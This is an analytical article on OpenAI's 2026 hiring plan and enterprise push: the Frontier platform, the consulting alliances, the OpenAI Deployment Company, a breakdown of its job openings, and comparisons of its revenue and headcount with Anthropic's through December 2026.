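In early February 2026, OpenAI launched Frontier, which customers use to build agents, connect them to their own software and supervise them. An agent on Frontier might work across a company's sales records, personnel system and internal support requests. The first customers included Uber and the insurer State Farm, according to *OpenAI partners with McKinsey, BCG, Accenture, and Capgemini* (Kahn, 2026). Later that month, OpenAI was still limiting Frontier to selected customers and few details were public, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI partners with major consulting firms to push Frontier agent platform*.

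On 23 February OpenAI announced "Frontier Alliances" with four consulting firms. McKinsey and Boston Consulting Group would mainly help executives decide where to use agents, while Accenture and Capgemini would do more of the technical work of connecting the agents to existing systems. OpenAI's forward deployed engineers would work alongside the consultants.

OpenAI said companies are limited by how they build and run agents, and that the limit "isn't model intelligence", according to *OpenAI teams up with McKinsey, BCG, Accenture, Capgemini for enterprise AI rollouts*. OpenAI had an interest in saying so because it was selling a product for this work. But the BBVA project somewhat supports the claim, since a new design made the tool much more accurate.

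Kahn presented Frontier as part of OpenAI's effort to overtake Anthropic in the business market. Axios' *OpenAI launches platform to manage AI agents* (2026) also pointed to Google, which already had strong relationships with large companies, so the business push looks a little less like a contest with Anthropic alone.

TechInformed's *OpenAI signs Frontier Alliances with four major consultancies* reports that Dresser, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, said OpenAI had turned to consultancies because they already had close relationships with the companies it wanted to reach. It also reports that in January, Friar, the chief financial officer, was already expecting business customers to supply close to half of revenue. Altman promised to slow hiring that same month. OpenAI's leaders apparently thought they could reach the revenue goal without a hiring surge, perhaps by relying on other companies'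 staff, so the goal alone can't explain the plan for 3,500 more people.

### Two deployment companies

When the FT's story appeared, OpenAI was also in advanced talks with TPG, Brookfield and Bain Capital about a joint venture to get more companies using its software, according to Tetley. The talks led to the OpenAI Deployment Company, which OpenAI announced on 11 May. Cooley, the law firm that advised OpenAI, confirms the connection in *OpenAI Forms New Joint Venture, OpenAI Deployment Company, and Acquires Tomoro* (2026).

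OpenAI owns a majority of the Deployment Company and controls it. TPG leads a group of 19 investment firms, consultancies and technology integrators in the venture, which started with more than $4 billion. Bloomberg put the company's value at $10 billion before that money, according to Private Equity Wire's *OpenAI launches $10bn AI deployment venture with PE partners*.

Much of the Deployment Company's workforce came through acquisitions. At launch, OpenAI agreed to buy Tomoro, a consulting and engineering firm, to supply about 150 engineers and deployment specialists. In July the Deployment Company agreed to buy Northslope, a firm whose founders had worked at Palantir. Axios' *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope* (2026) reported that the deal would bring its total to "hundreds" of forward deployed engineers. Ojstersek gives a total of about 200 people in August.

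The Deployment Company has its own staff, and OpenAI planned to lend it some engineers while it grew. Jarvis told Ojstersek that OpenAI wanted to keep its internal team fairly small and expand the Deployment Company instead. If the ambassadors in the FT's story included engineers who work at customers' offices, many of them may therefore have joined the Deployment Company.

OpenAI doesn't appear to have said whether the Deployment Company's staff count towards the 8,000. It controls the company, so it could reasonably include them. But the FT's sources gave the target before the venture existed, and they may have meant only OpenAI's direct employees. The 200 people there in August would be about 6% of the planned increase. This will matter more if the Deployment Company keeps growing, since OpenAI could then get closer to 8,000 by buying consulting firms.

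Anthropic had announced a similar business on 4 May, a week before OpenAI. Its main partners are the investment firms Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman and the bank Goldman Sachs, which also invested in OpenAI's venture. Chowdhry (2026), in *Anthropic Partners With Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman, And Goldman*, puts its size at $1.5 billion. Anthropic and its partners (2026) describe it as a standalone company with some of Anthropic's engineers on its team.

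The new firm focuses on mid-sized customers, such as local banks and regional health systems, that don't have the staff to build these tools themselves. Anthropic's *Building a new enterprise AI services company* (2026) gives the example of a group of medical practices whose doctors spend hours a day on paperwork. Engineers would talk to the doctors and IT staff before building tools that fit into the software they already use. Anthropic relies on consultancies such as Accenture, Deloitte and PwC to serve the largest companies. Under this arrangement, the new firm would compete with the big consultancies mostly for mid-sized customers, although Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic takes shot at consulting industry in joint venture*, described it as their direct competitor.

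OpenAI had been negotiating with its venture's investors since at least March, so the venture was probably not a copy of Anthropic's, despite the timing. Both companies, like others, were probably responding to a shortage of engineers at their customers. According to TechRadar's *Who really needs Forward Deployed Engineers around AI?*, Amazon's cloud business announced a $1 billion organisation to place thousands of engineers with customers. *One of the fastest-growing jobs in Silicon Valley* (Fore, 2026) also describes large technology companies copying Palantir. OpenAI would probably have wanted more of these engineers even if Anthropic had been a weaker competitor.

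### How many of the openings involved customers

At least 146 of the 750 openings on OpenAI's careers page were in teams that work with customers or sales partners, which gives a rough idea of how much of the hiring was for this kind of work. The list is probably from August, because FirstIn's *OpenAI hiring trends*, which tracks job adverts, counted 749 openings on 21 August.

| Team | Openings |
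|---|---|
| Sales | 39 |
| Technical Success (includes deployment managers) | 39 |
| Support Delivery | 18 |
| Forward Deployed Engineering | 15 |
| Partnerships | 13 |
| Go To Market (mostly sales and engineers who advise customers) | 12 |
| OpenAI for Gov | 10 |
| Total | 146 |

That is 19% of the openings. If the same share applied to the whole plan, fewer than 700 of the 3,500 extra people would work with customers. The number working with business customers may be slightly lower, because some support staff would also help individual users.

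Much of the other hiring had little to do with winning business from Anthropic. OpenAI had 30 openings in data centre design, 26 in computer hardware, about 20 in robotics and 15 in consumer devices. Another 17 were for selling advertising or helping advertisers. Applied AI Engineering, which had about 50 openings, works on ChatGPT, advertising and some business products. But product jobs can also serve companies, such as the 14 openings on the Codex engineering team.

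Of the 39 sales jobs, 20 were only in offices outside the United States, such as those in Tokyo, Singapore and Sydney. We can't tell from Ramp's American data whether OpenAI was losing customers to Anthropic in those places. OpenAI may simply have been expanding into countries where it had few salespeople.

Job adverts are an imperfect guide to hiring, since one advert can lead to several hires or none. FirstIn found a research job that had been open for more than three years. The list also dates from five months after the FT's story, and OpenAI may have filled many sales jobs by then. It leaves out people who joined through acquisitions, such as Tomoro's engineers. Even so, work with customers could have made up most of the plan only if the list badly underrepresents it.

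### Do more staff win business customers?

The argument for hiring more staff is that large companies want working systems, and access to a model is only a small part of one. Axios argued in July that as the leading models become more alike, companies find it harder to compete on performance alone, so helping customers use the models matters more. When Anthropic announced its services company, its chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, said that business demand for Claude was "significantly outpacing any single delivery model". OpenAI and Anthropic both sell this kind of help, so they have a reason to say customers need it, but they were also spending a lot of money on it.

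Anthropic's success is a reason to doubt that a larger staff would help OpenAI win business customers. In March, Anthropic was winning most first-time buyers in Ramp's data with a smaller workforce than OpenAI's. Most of those buyers were probably too small for an AI company to send them an engineer, so their choices are weak evidence about large companies. But Anthropic was probably also ahead in total business revenue, which comes mostly from large customers.

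Anthropic's customers may well have needed people to help them use Claude, but Anthropic didn't have to employ them all, because other companies' staff did some of the work. In March it announced a $100 million investment in a network of consulting and technology partners, and by July it had more than 100 partners (Haranas, 2026, *Anthropic’s 5 Huge Hires From OpenAI, Google, Microsoft And xAI In 2026*). OpenAI also put $150 million into a partner network of its own, and by November it had hired executives from Google Cloud and Amazon's cloud business to run it (Haranas, 2026, *5 Big OpenAI Partner Executive Hires From AWS And Google Cloud*).

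Consultants may also be better at some of this work, because reorganising a company around new tools is partly a management problem that more engineers won't necessarily solve. Arun Chandrasekaran, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told the Journal that AI companies have technical skill but lack consultants' access to boards and senior executives. OpenAI replied that it often discusses AI strategy with boards.

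Customers can also change suppliers, and most of OpenAI's customers in Ramp's data already pay Anthropic too. A system that OpenAI's engineers have built around its models may be harder to drop than a subscription. But the customer could reuse many of the system's data connections and tests with another model, so the engineers' work might also make Claude easier to try.

The product seems to have mattered more than hiring, judging by two explanations of changes in the market. Dresser credited coding for Anthropic's early lead, and Kharazian linked OpenAI's faster growth in August to its latest products. Neither explanation involves the size of a sales or engineering team. Hiring may still have an effect, because a large project can take months to bring in much revenue.

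OpenAI's engineers can also help only a small number of customers at once. The internal team and the Deployment Company had about 340 people in total in August. Even if all of them were engineers with only one project each, teams of one to five could work with about 70 to 340 customers. OpenAI says more than a million businesses have adopted its products. But a few hundred very large customers could still be worth a great deal, since a small fraction of businesses supplies most of the revenue.

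More staff are therefore most likely to help OpenAI with big companies that already use its products. Zhao reports that the Deployment Company would give priority to long-standing OpenAI customers for its first projects. If those projects work, the customers will spend more with OpenAI, but its share of customers in Ramp's index won't change, because they already pay OpenAI.

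## What had happened by December 2026

By early December 2026, OpenAI's annualised revenue was about twice what it had been when the FT reported the hiring plan. It had grown slowly in the spring, very fast in the summer and hardly at all since September, which is hard to explain by steady hiring. Outsiders couldn't tell whether the company was close to 8,000 employees, because it had published no headcount.

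### OpenAI's headcount after March

If OpenAI had grown at an even pace from 4,500 employees on 21 March to 8,000 at the end of the year, it would have had about 5,700 at the end of June, 6,900 at the end of September and 7,700 on 5 December. No reliable headcount exists to compare with these figures. The last dated count, roughly 4,500 in The Information's July organisation chart, would put OpenAI at least 1,200 people behind that pace, but it was probably out of date.

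TrueUp, a site that tracks technology companies and their job openings, has higher estimates, but they contradict each other. Three undated copies of its OpenAI page give 8,000, 6,000 and 7,000 employees. The newest executives listed on the 8,000 and 6,000 pages joined in June, and those on the 7,000 page joined in July. The 8,000 page seems to be slightly older than the 6,000 page, so the estimate apparently fell by 2,000 in a few weeks and later rose by 1,000, which a real workforce would not do. The 7,000 figure would put OpenAI on schedule if it described mid-October and well ahead of schedule if it described July, so it can't be used to judge OpenAI's progress without a date.

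Acquisitions helped a little. OpenAI gained roughly 150 people by buying the consulting firm Tomoro, about as many as it planned to hire every 12 days. They count toward its headcount only if OpenAI includes the Deployment Company's staff.

OpenAI also lost at least 11 executives and project leaders between April and mid-July, according to iFeng's *OpenAI乱套了，11员大将集体跑路* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site. Eleven departures make almost no difference to a headcount of several thousand. Several of those who left had run the kinds of project that OpenAI was cutting back, such as Bill Peebles of Sora and Kevin Weil of OpenAI for Science. Three leaders of its Stargate computing project went to Meta. Anthropic recruited from OpenAI too, as CRN's July list of its biggest hires shows, but without a count of such moves we can't tell whether they slowed OpenAI's growth.

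Job adverts are better evidence of what kind of people OpenAI wanted. Epoch AI found that sales and related jobs rose from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's openings over a year. The 28% is higher than the 19% in August's list of openings, perhaps because Epoch uses a broader category or a different month. Anthropic's share also rose, from 17% to 31%, so OpenAI's shift towards sales doesn't necessarily mean it was losing customers.

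### New people in charge of sales

OpenAI recruited well-known executives for its business push in the first half of the year. *OpenAI 5 Huge Hires From Google, Meta, OpenClaw And ServiceNow In 2026* (Haranas, 2026) lists among them the marketing chief of the software company ServiceNow and the head of Google Cloud's partner programmes. OpenAI then lost three of the people leading that push within about six weeks.

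Simo, who had called Anthropic's success a "wake-up call", stepped down in July for health reasons. Lightcap, who had described the gap in OpenAI's business products the previous December, moved from chief operating officer to special projects in April and announced on 12 August that he was leaving. Dresser announced her departure the same week. She had been OpenAI's first chief revenue officer and had held the job for about eight months, according to iFeng's *OpenAI被曝ARR破2000亿，官宣首席营收官再换帅* (2026), a Chinese summary of Bloomberg's reporting.

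Dali Rajic, who had been president and chief operating officer of Wiz, a cybersecurity company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, succeeded Dresser. OpenAI said that Rajic would build a sales operation to support its global expansion. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Hires New Chief Revenue Officer After Less Than a Year* (2026) also reported the appointment.

Weak sales do not obviously explain the change. Annualised revenue was more than 20% higher in July than in June, with business revenue up 32%, according to an internal memo that Bloomberg obtained. But sales had grown much more slowly in the spring, and OpenAI may have begun looking for a new revenue chief then. Rajic arrived with four and a half months of the hiring plan left, so salespeople who joined under Rajic had little time to affect revenue in 2026.

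### Anthropic's staff and revenue per employee

Anthropic's workforce grew from about 940 people at the end of 2024 to about 5,300 on 30 September 2026, an annual rate of 170%. OpenAI planned to grow by 110% a year, but this meant adding more people, at more than 12 a day compared with Anthropic's average of just under 7.

That average may understate Anthropic's recent hiring. If its workforce grew by the same percentage every month, it gained about 2,100 people between the end of March and the end of September, or 11 a day. In that case, Anthropic was hiring almost as fast as OpenAI, which was trying to win back the business customers it was losing to Anthropic. This fits the view that AI companies were hiring because demand was growing, whether or not they were behind a rival.

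Anthropic also earned more from each employee. EconoTimes reported that its revenue per employee, based on earned rather than annualised revenue, was over $6.6 million for the 12 months to 30 September, up from $1.4 million a year earlier. The calculation evidently uses the number of staff at the end of the period, since $6.6 million multiplied by 5,300 is $35 billion, about what Anthropic would have earned over those 12 months.

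Calculated the same way, OpenAI's revenue per employee in 2025 was about $3.3 million, based on revenue of $13.07 billion and roughly 4,000 employees. That put it well ahead of Anthropic, but by the third quarter of 2026 it was behind. In that quarter alone, Anthropic's revenue per employee was $3.2 million. OpenAI's was about $1.5 million if its hiring was on schedule, and $2.2 million if it hadn't added anyone since March.

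The $2.2 million is a maximum, because OpenAI almost certainly had more than 4,500 people by then. Epoch AI notes a similar problem with its own estimates, since the latest staff counts for both companies are older than the latest revenue figures. Dividing recent revenue by an older headcount overstates revenue per employee when a company is growing.

The comparison is also weak evidence of how good either company's salespeople are. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure and $3.2 billion on personnel. An AI company with plenty of demand can raise its revenue by renting more chips, without hiring anyone.

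### Revenue from April to September

Anthropic overtook OpenAI in quarterly revenue between April and June (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO*). The table gives earned revenue as each company counts it.

| Quarter of 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| January to March | just under $6 billion (estimate) | $4.7 billion |
| April to June | about $6.7 billion | $11.6 billion |
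| July to September | $10 billion | $16.8 billion |

The first OpenAI figure is an estimate based on the company's statement that it was earning $2 billion a month in March. The second comes from The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*, which reported growth of nearly 50% over the previous quarter. Anthropic's second-quarter figure is its first-half revenue minus Sacra's first-quarter figure.

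In the second quarter, OpenAI's revenue grew by about 13% while Anthropic's more than doubled. Anthropic had told investors to expect revenue of $10.9 billion for the quarter, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO, potentially beating OpenAI to Wall Street*, and beat that by about $700 million. Its annualised revenue had passed $47 billion by late May, according to Futurum Group.

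OpenAI recovered in the third quarter. Its revenue grew by a slightly higher percentage than Anthropic's, although Anthropic still added more dollars. Anthropic's 45% growth was a sharp slowdown by its own standards. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, blamed the slowdown partly on products. He said that users disliked several versions of Anthropic's Opus model, its Fable model had problems with data retention, and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. He also mentioned claims that customers use less AI in the summer, but a seasonal dip should have affected OpenAI as well.

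Business customers drove much of OpenAI's recovery. OpenAI told prospective investors that its annualised revenue had grown by 77% during the quarter, and the business part by 107% (Wheatley, 2026, *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*). If business customers supplied 43% of revenue at the end of June, these growth rates would have raised their share to half by the end of September, three months ahead of OpenAI's forecast. If they supplied 45.5%, business revenue would have equalled consumer revenue by the start of August at the growth rates in Bloomberg's memo. Both starting shares are plausible, since the share was a little over 40% in March.

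### How the companies count sales through partners

Suppose a customer pays a cloud company $100 to use an AI model, and the cloud company keeps $25. Anthropic counts $100 as revenue and $25 as a cost. OpenAI counts only the $75 it receives. Both have $75 left to pay for computing and staff, but Anthropic's revenue looks a third higher. Accountants call Anthropic's method gross and OpenAI's net.

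This difference caused a stock market scare in October. In August the press had widely reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was $68 billion. On 8 October the FT reported that OpenAI had told investors it was approaching $50 billion, and technology shares fell. A source explained that the $68 billion included partners' gross sales, to make it comparable with Anthropic's figures, while the $50 billion was net. Bloomberg had put OpenAI's annualised revenue at just over $40 billion in August, apparently on the net basis, so revenue had grown since then rather than fallen.

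The choice of method affects which company was ahead. Dresser's April estimate would cut Anthropic's revenue by a little over 25%. The same cut would give Anthropic about $8.5 billion in the second quarter and $12.3 billion in the third, still more than OpenAI earned in either.

The two companies' revenues are closer when OpenAI's is counted the way Anthropic counts its own. The $68 billion gross figure was 1.4 times the net figure from October, or 1.7 times the one from August. If partners' sales raised OpenAI's quarterly revenue in the same proportion, its comparable total was $9 billion to $11.4 billion in the second quarter and $14 billion to $17 billion in the third. Anthropic was therefore ahead in the second quarter by either method, though perhaps only slightly. In the third, customers may have spent about as much on OpenAI's models as on Anthropic's, with Anthropic keeping more of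 the money.

These adjustments are rough because the share of sales through partners can change from quarter to quarter. But they are a reason not to treat the gap between $16.8 billion and $10 billion as a measure of how many customers OpenAI had lost.

### The flat autumn

OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20% below internal expectations. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, took these figures from a Wall Street Journal report that cited unnamed sources.

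A 20% shortfall means OpenAI had expected about $62 billion. That target already allowed for a slowdown. Even if OpenAI expected to reach it by the end of November, it was planning for growth of about 12% a month, little more than half its third-quarter pace.

Neither individual users nor businesses raised their spending as much as OpenAI had hoped, according to Park (2026), in *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아*, a Korean summary of the same report. So losing business customers to Anthropic doesn't fully explain the stall. Park also relays the Journal's remark that OpenAI had spent most of the year catching up with Anthropic. That fits the popular explanation of the hiring plan, but it describes the whole year and doesn't show why OpenAI chose a target of 8,000.

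OpenAI wouldn't tell Fortune how it calculates annualised revenue. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) describes the figure as income from active subscriptions plus a year's usage projected from recent data. If that is right, a few weeks of heavy use can raise the figure quickly, and some of the summer's growth may have been temporary.

Quarterly revenue can also keep rising while the annualised figure is flat. At $50 billion a year, OpenAI earns about $4.2 billion a month, compared with an average of $3.3 billion in the third quarter. At that rate, it would earn about $12.5 billion in the fourth quarter, 25% more than in the third. The company told the Journal that advertising was growing quickly, and Park puts annualised advertising revenue at $3 billion.

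### Brockman's memo and what it means for hiring

On 3 December, the day of the Journal's report, Greg Brockman told staff in a memo that OpenAI's main measure of success would be "time-discounted revenue". Bloomberg saw the memo, and Constantin summarised Bloomberg's report. Brockman said projects should aim for results in six months rather than two years, and staff should consider a project's effect on revenue before starting it. He warned against "proxy metrics" such as weekly users, which "require a second step to turn into revenue".

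Discounting means treating money as worth less the later it arrives. If OpenAI used a rate of 50% a year, for example, it would count $1 million due in six months as about $816,000, and the same amount due in two years as about $444,000. Bloomberg's account, as Constantin relays it, gives no rate, so it's unclear how strongly the new measure favours quick results.

OpenAI's code red in December 2025 was an attempt to get more people to use ChatGPT more often. A year later, Brockman told staff in a memo not to chase user numbers for their own sake. OpenAI still planned to increase its 1.2 billion weekly users, according to a person familiar with the matter.

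Constantin's account doesn't mention hiring, but the new measure should favour salespeople who can get existing customers to spend more next month, and people who sell adverts. An engineer on a customer project that lasts more than a year is harder to justify, unless the customer pays as the work progresses. Brockman made exceptions for long-term bets such as AI drug development and for work on reasoning models, so research jobs may be safer than the six-month rule suggests.

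Headcount is a proxy metric in Brockman's sense, because new employees bring in money only if they sell or build something customers buy. Managers who took the memo seriously would have less reason to fill jobs just to reach 8,000 by New Year.

OpenAI could afford to keep hiring. It had more than $130 billion in cash and expected to burn $45 billion in 2026. Another 3,500 people might cost $1.3 billion a year in cash, about 3% of that burn. But OpenAI was struggling to close a $20 billion funding round and preparing to go public in 2027, after Anthropic had raised $81 billion in its own share sale. Investors reading a prospectus would see the full cost of new staff, including their shares, next to revenue that had stopped growing.

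OpenAI was still planning for rapid growth, aiming for $105 billion of revenue in 2027, according to dpa-AFX's *Presse* (2026), a German news agency report. That is more than twice its annualised revenue at the end of November. The target could lead OpenAI to hire many more salespeople, or to hire only people who can help reach it within a year.

### How much can the hiring explain?

The best argument for the hiring is that business revenue took off in the summer, when salespeople who joined in the spring might have begun to bring in money. New salespeople need time to learn the products and close deals. If OpenAI was on schedule, it would have added about 1,200 people by the end of June.

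The new sales and customer staff are unlikely to be the main reason business spending grew, because the increase was so large. If business customers supplied 43% of revenue at the end of June, their annualised spending rose by about $13 billion over the next three months. Between 19% and 28% of the 1,200 new staff, or roughly 240 to 350 people, would have worked in sales or with customers. Each would have had to bring in $37 million to $55 million of annualised revenue to produce all that growth. OpenAI's annualised revenue per employee was about $7 million at the end of September, if its hiring was on schedule.

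Averages can be misleading here, because some business customers spend far more than others and one engineer might save a very large contract. Some of the other new staff also built products that businesses buy. But the new sales and support staff could explain most of the growth only if nearly all of them had been extraordinarily successful within months of joining.

A second problem is that annualised revenue stayed flat in October and November, when OpenAI should have had more salespeople than in July and the summer's recruits should have been better at their jobs. The extra staff may have stopped revenue from falling, but there is no way to tell from the company's totals.

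OpenAI's growth in the spring and summer fits the timing of new products better than that of new hiring. When OpenAI announced its new funding on 27 February, it reported 1.6 million weekly Codex users, more than triple the number at the start of the year. Codex passed 2 million by the end of March, before anyone hired under the plan could have made much difference. In August, Kharazian linked OpenAI's faster growth among Ramp's clients to products that developers liked. The Information also credited newer models and business products for OpenAI's growth in the third quarter.

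Products explain the autumn's lack of revenue growth less well. OpenAI's *Recent news* dates the general release of GPT-6 to 7 October and GPT-6.1 Terra to 26 October, and GPT-6.2 followed in November, but revenue did not visibly grow. The Journal's sources blamed the poor reception of GPT-6.2, parts of which one early tester "genuinely hated", but a model released in November can't explain why revenue didn't grow in October. Nor can Google's Neon model, which Forlini reports was taking market share, because it came out in late November. Revenue might have risen in October and then fallen back, which monthly figures would show.

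Price changes and special offers could have mattered as much as new models. A price cut lowers revenue from existing customers at once, and any extra use comes later. A free trial of Codex adds users at first but revenue only when the trial ends. OpenAI projects a year's usage from recent data, which would magnify either effect. Anyone who doesn't know the dates of these offers could easily credit a sales team for growth that came from a trial ending.

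To test fairly whether the extra staff increased spending, OpenAI could compare companies that received a new deployment manager or engineer with similar companies that didn't, before and after the help began. If spending doubled in the first group and rose by 80% in the second, the extra staff could account for about 20 percentage points of the growth. The two groups' spending would need to have been growing at the same rate beforehand. That condition is hard to meet because OpenAI sends engineers to its most important customers, which may already have been planning to spend more.

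Comparing countries is another possible test, since just over half of the sales jobs in August's list of openings were based only outside the United States. If OpenAI opened its Tokyo and Sydney sales teams at different times, growth in business revenue should have sped up first in the country whose team started first. New models and price changes usually reach both countries at about the same time, so they wouldn't produce that pattern.

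Outsiders can't run either test because they don't have OpenAI's customer accounts or its staff numbers by team. But they could use job adverts to find out when and where OpenAI was looking for salespeople. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* includes a daily archive of adverts at OpenAI and Anthropic, which would also show whether OpenAI started advertising more sales jobs before or after Anthropic's revenue began growing rapidly in early 2026.
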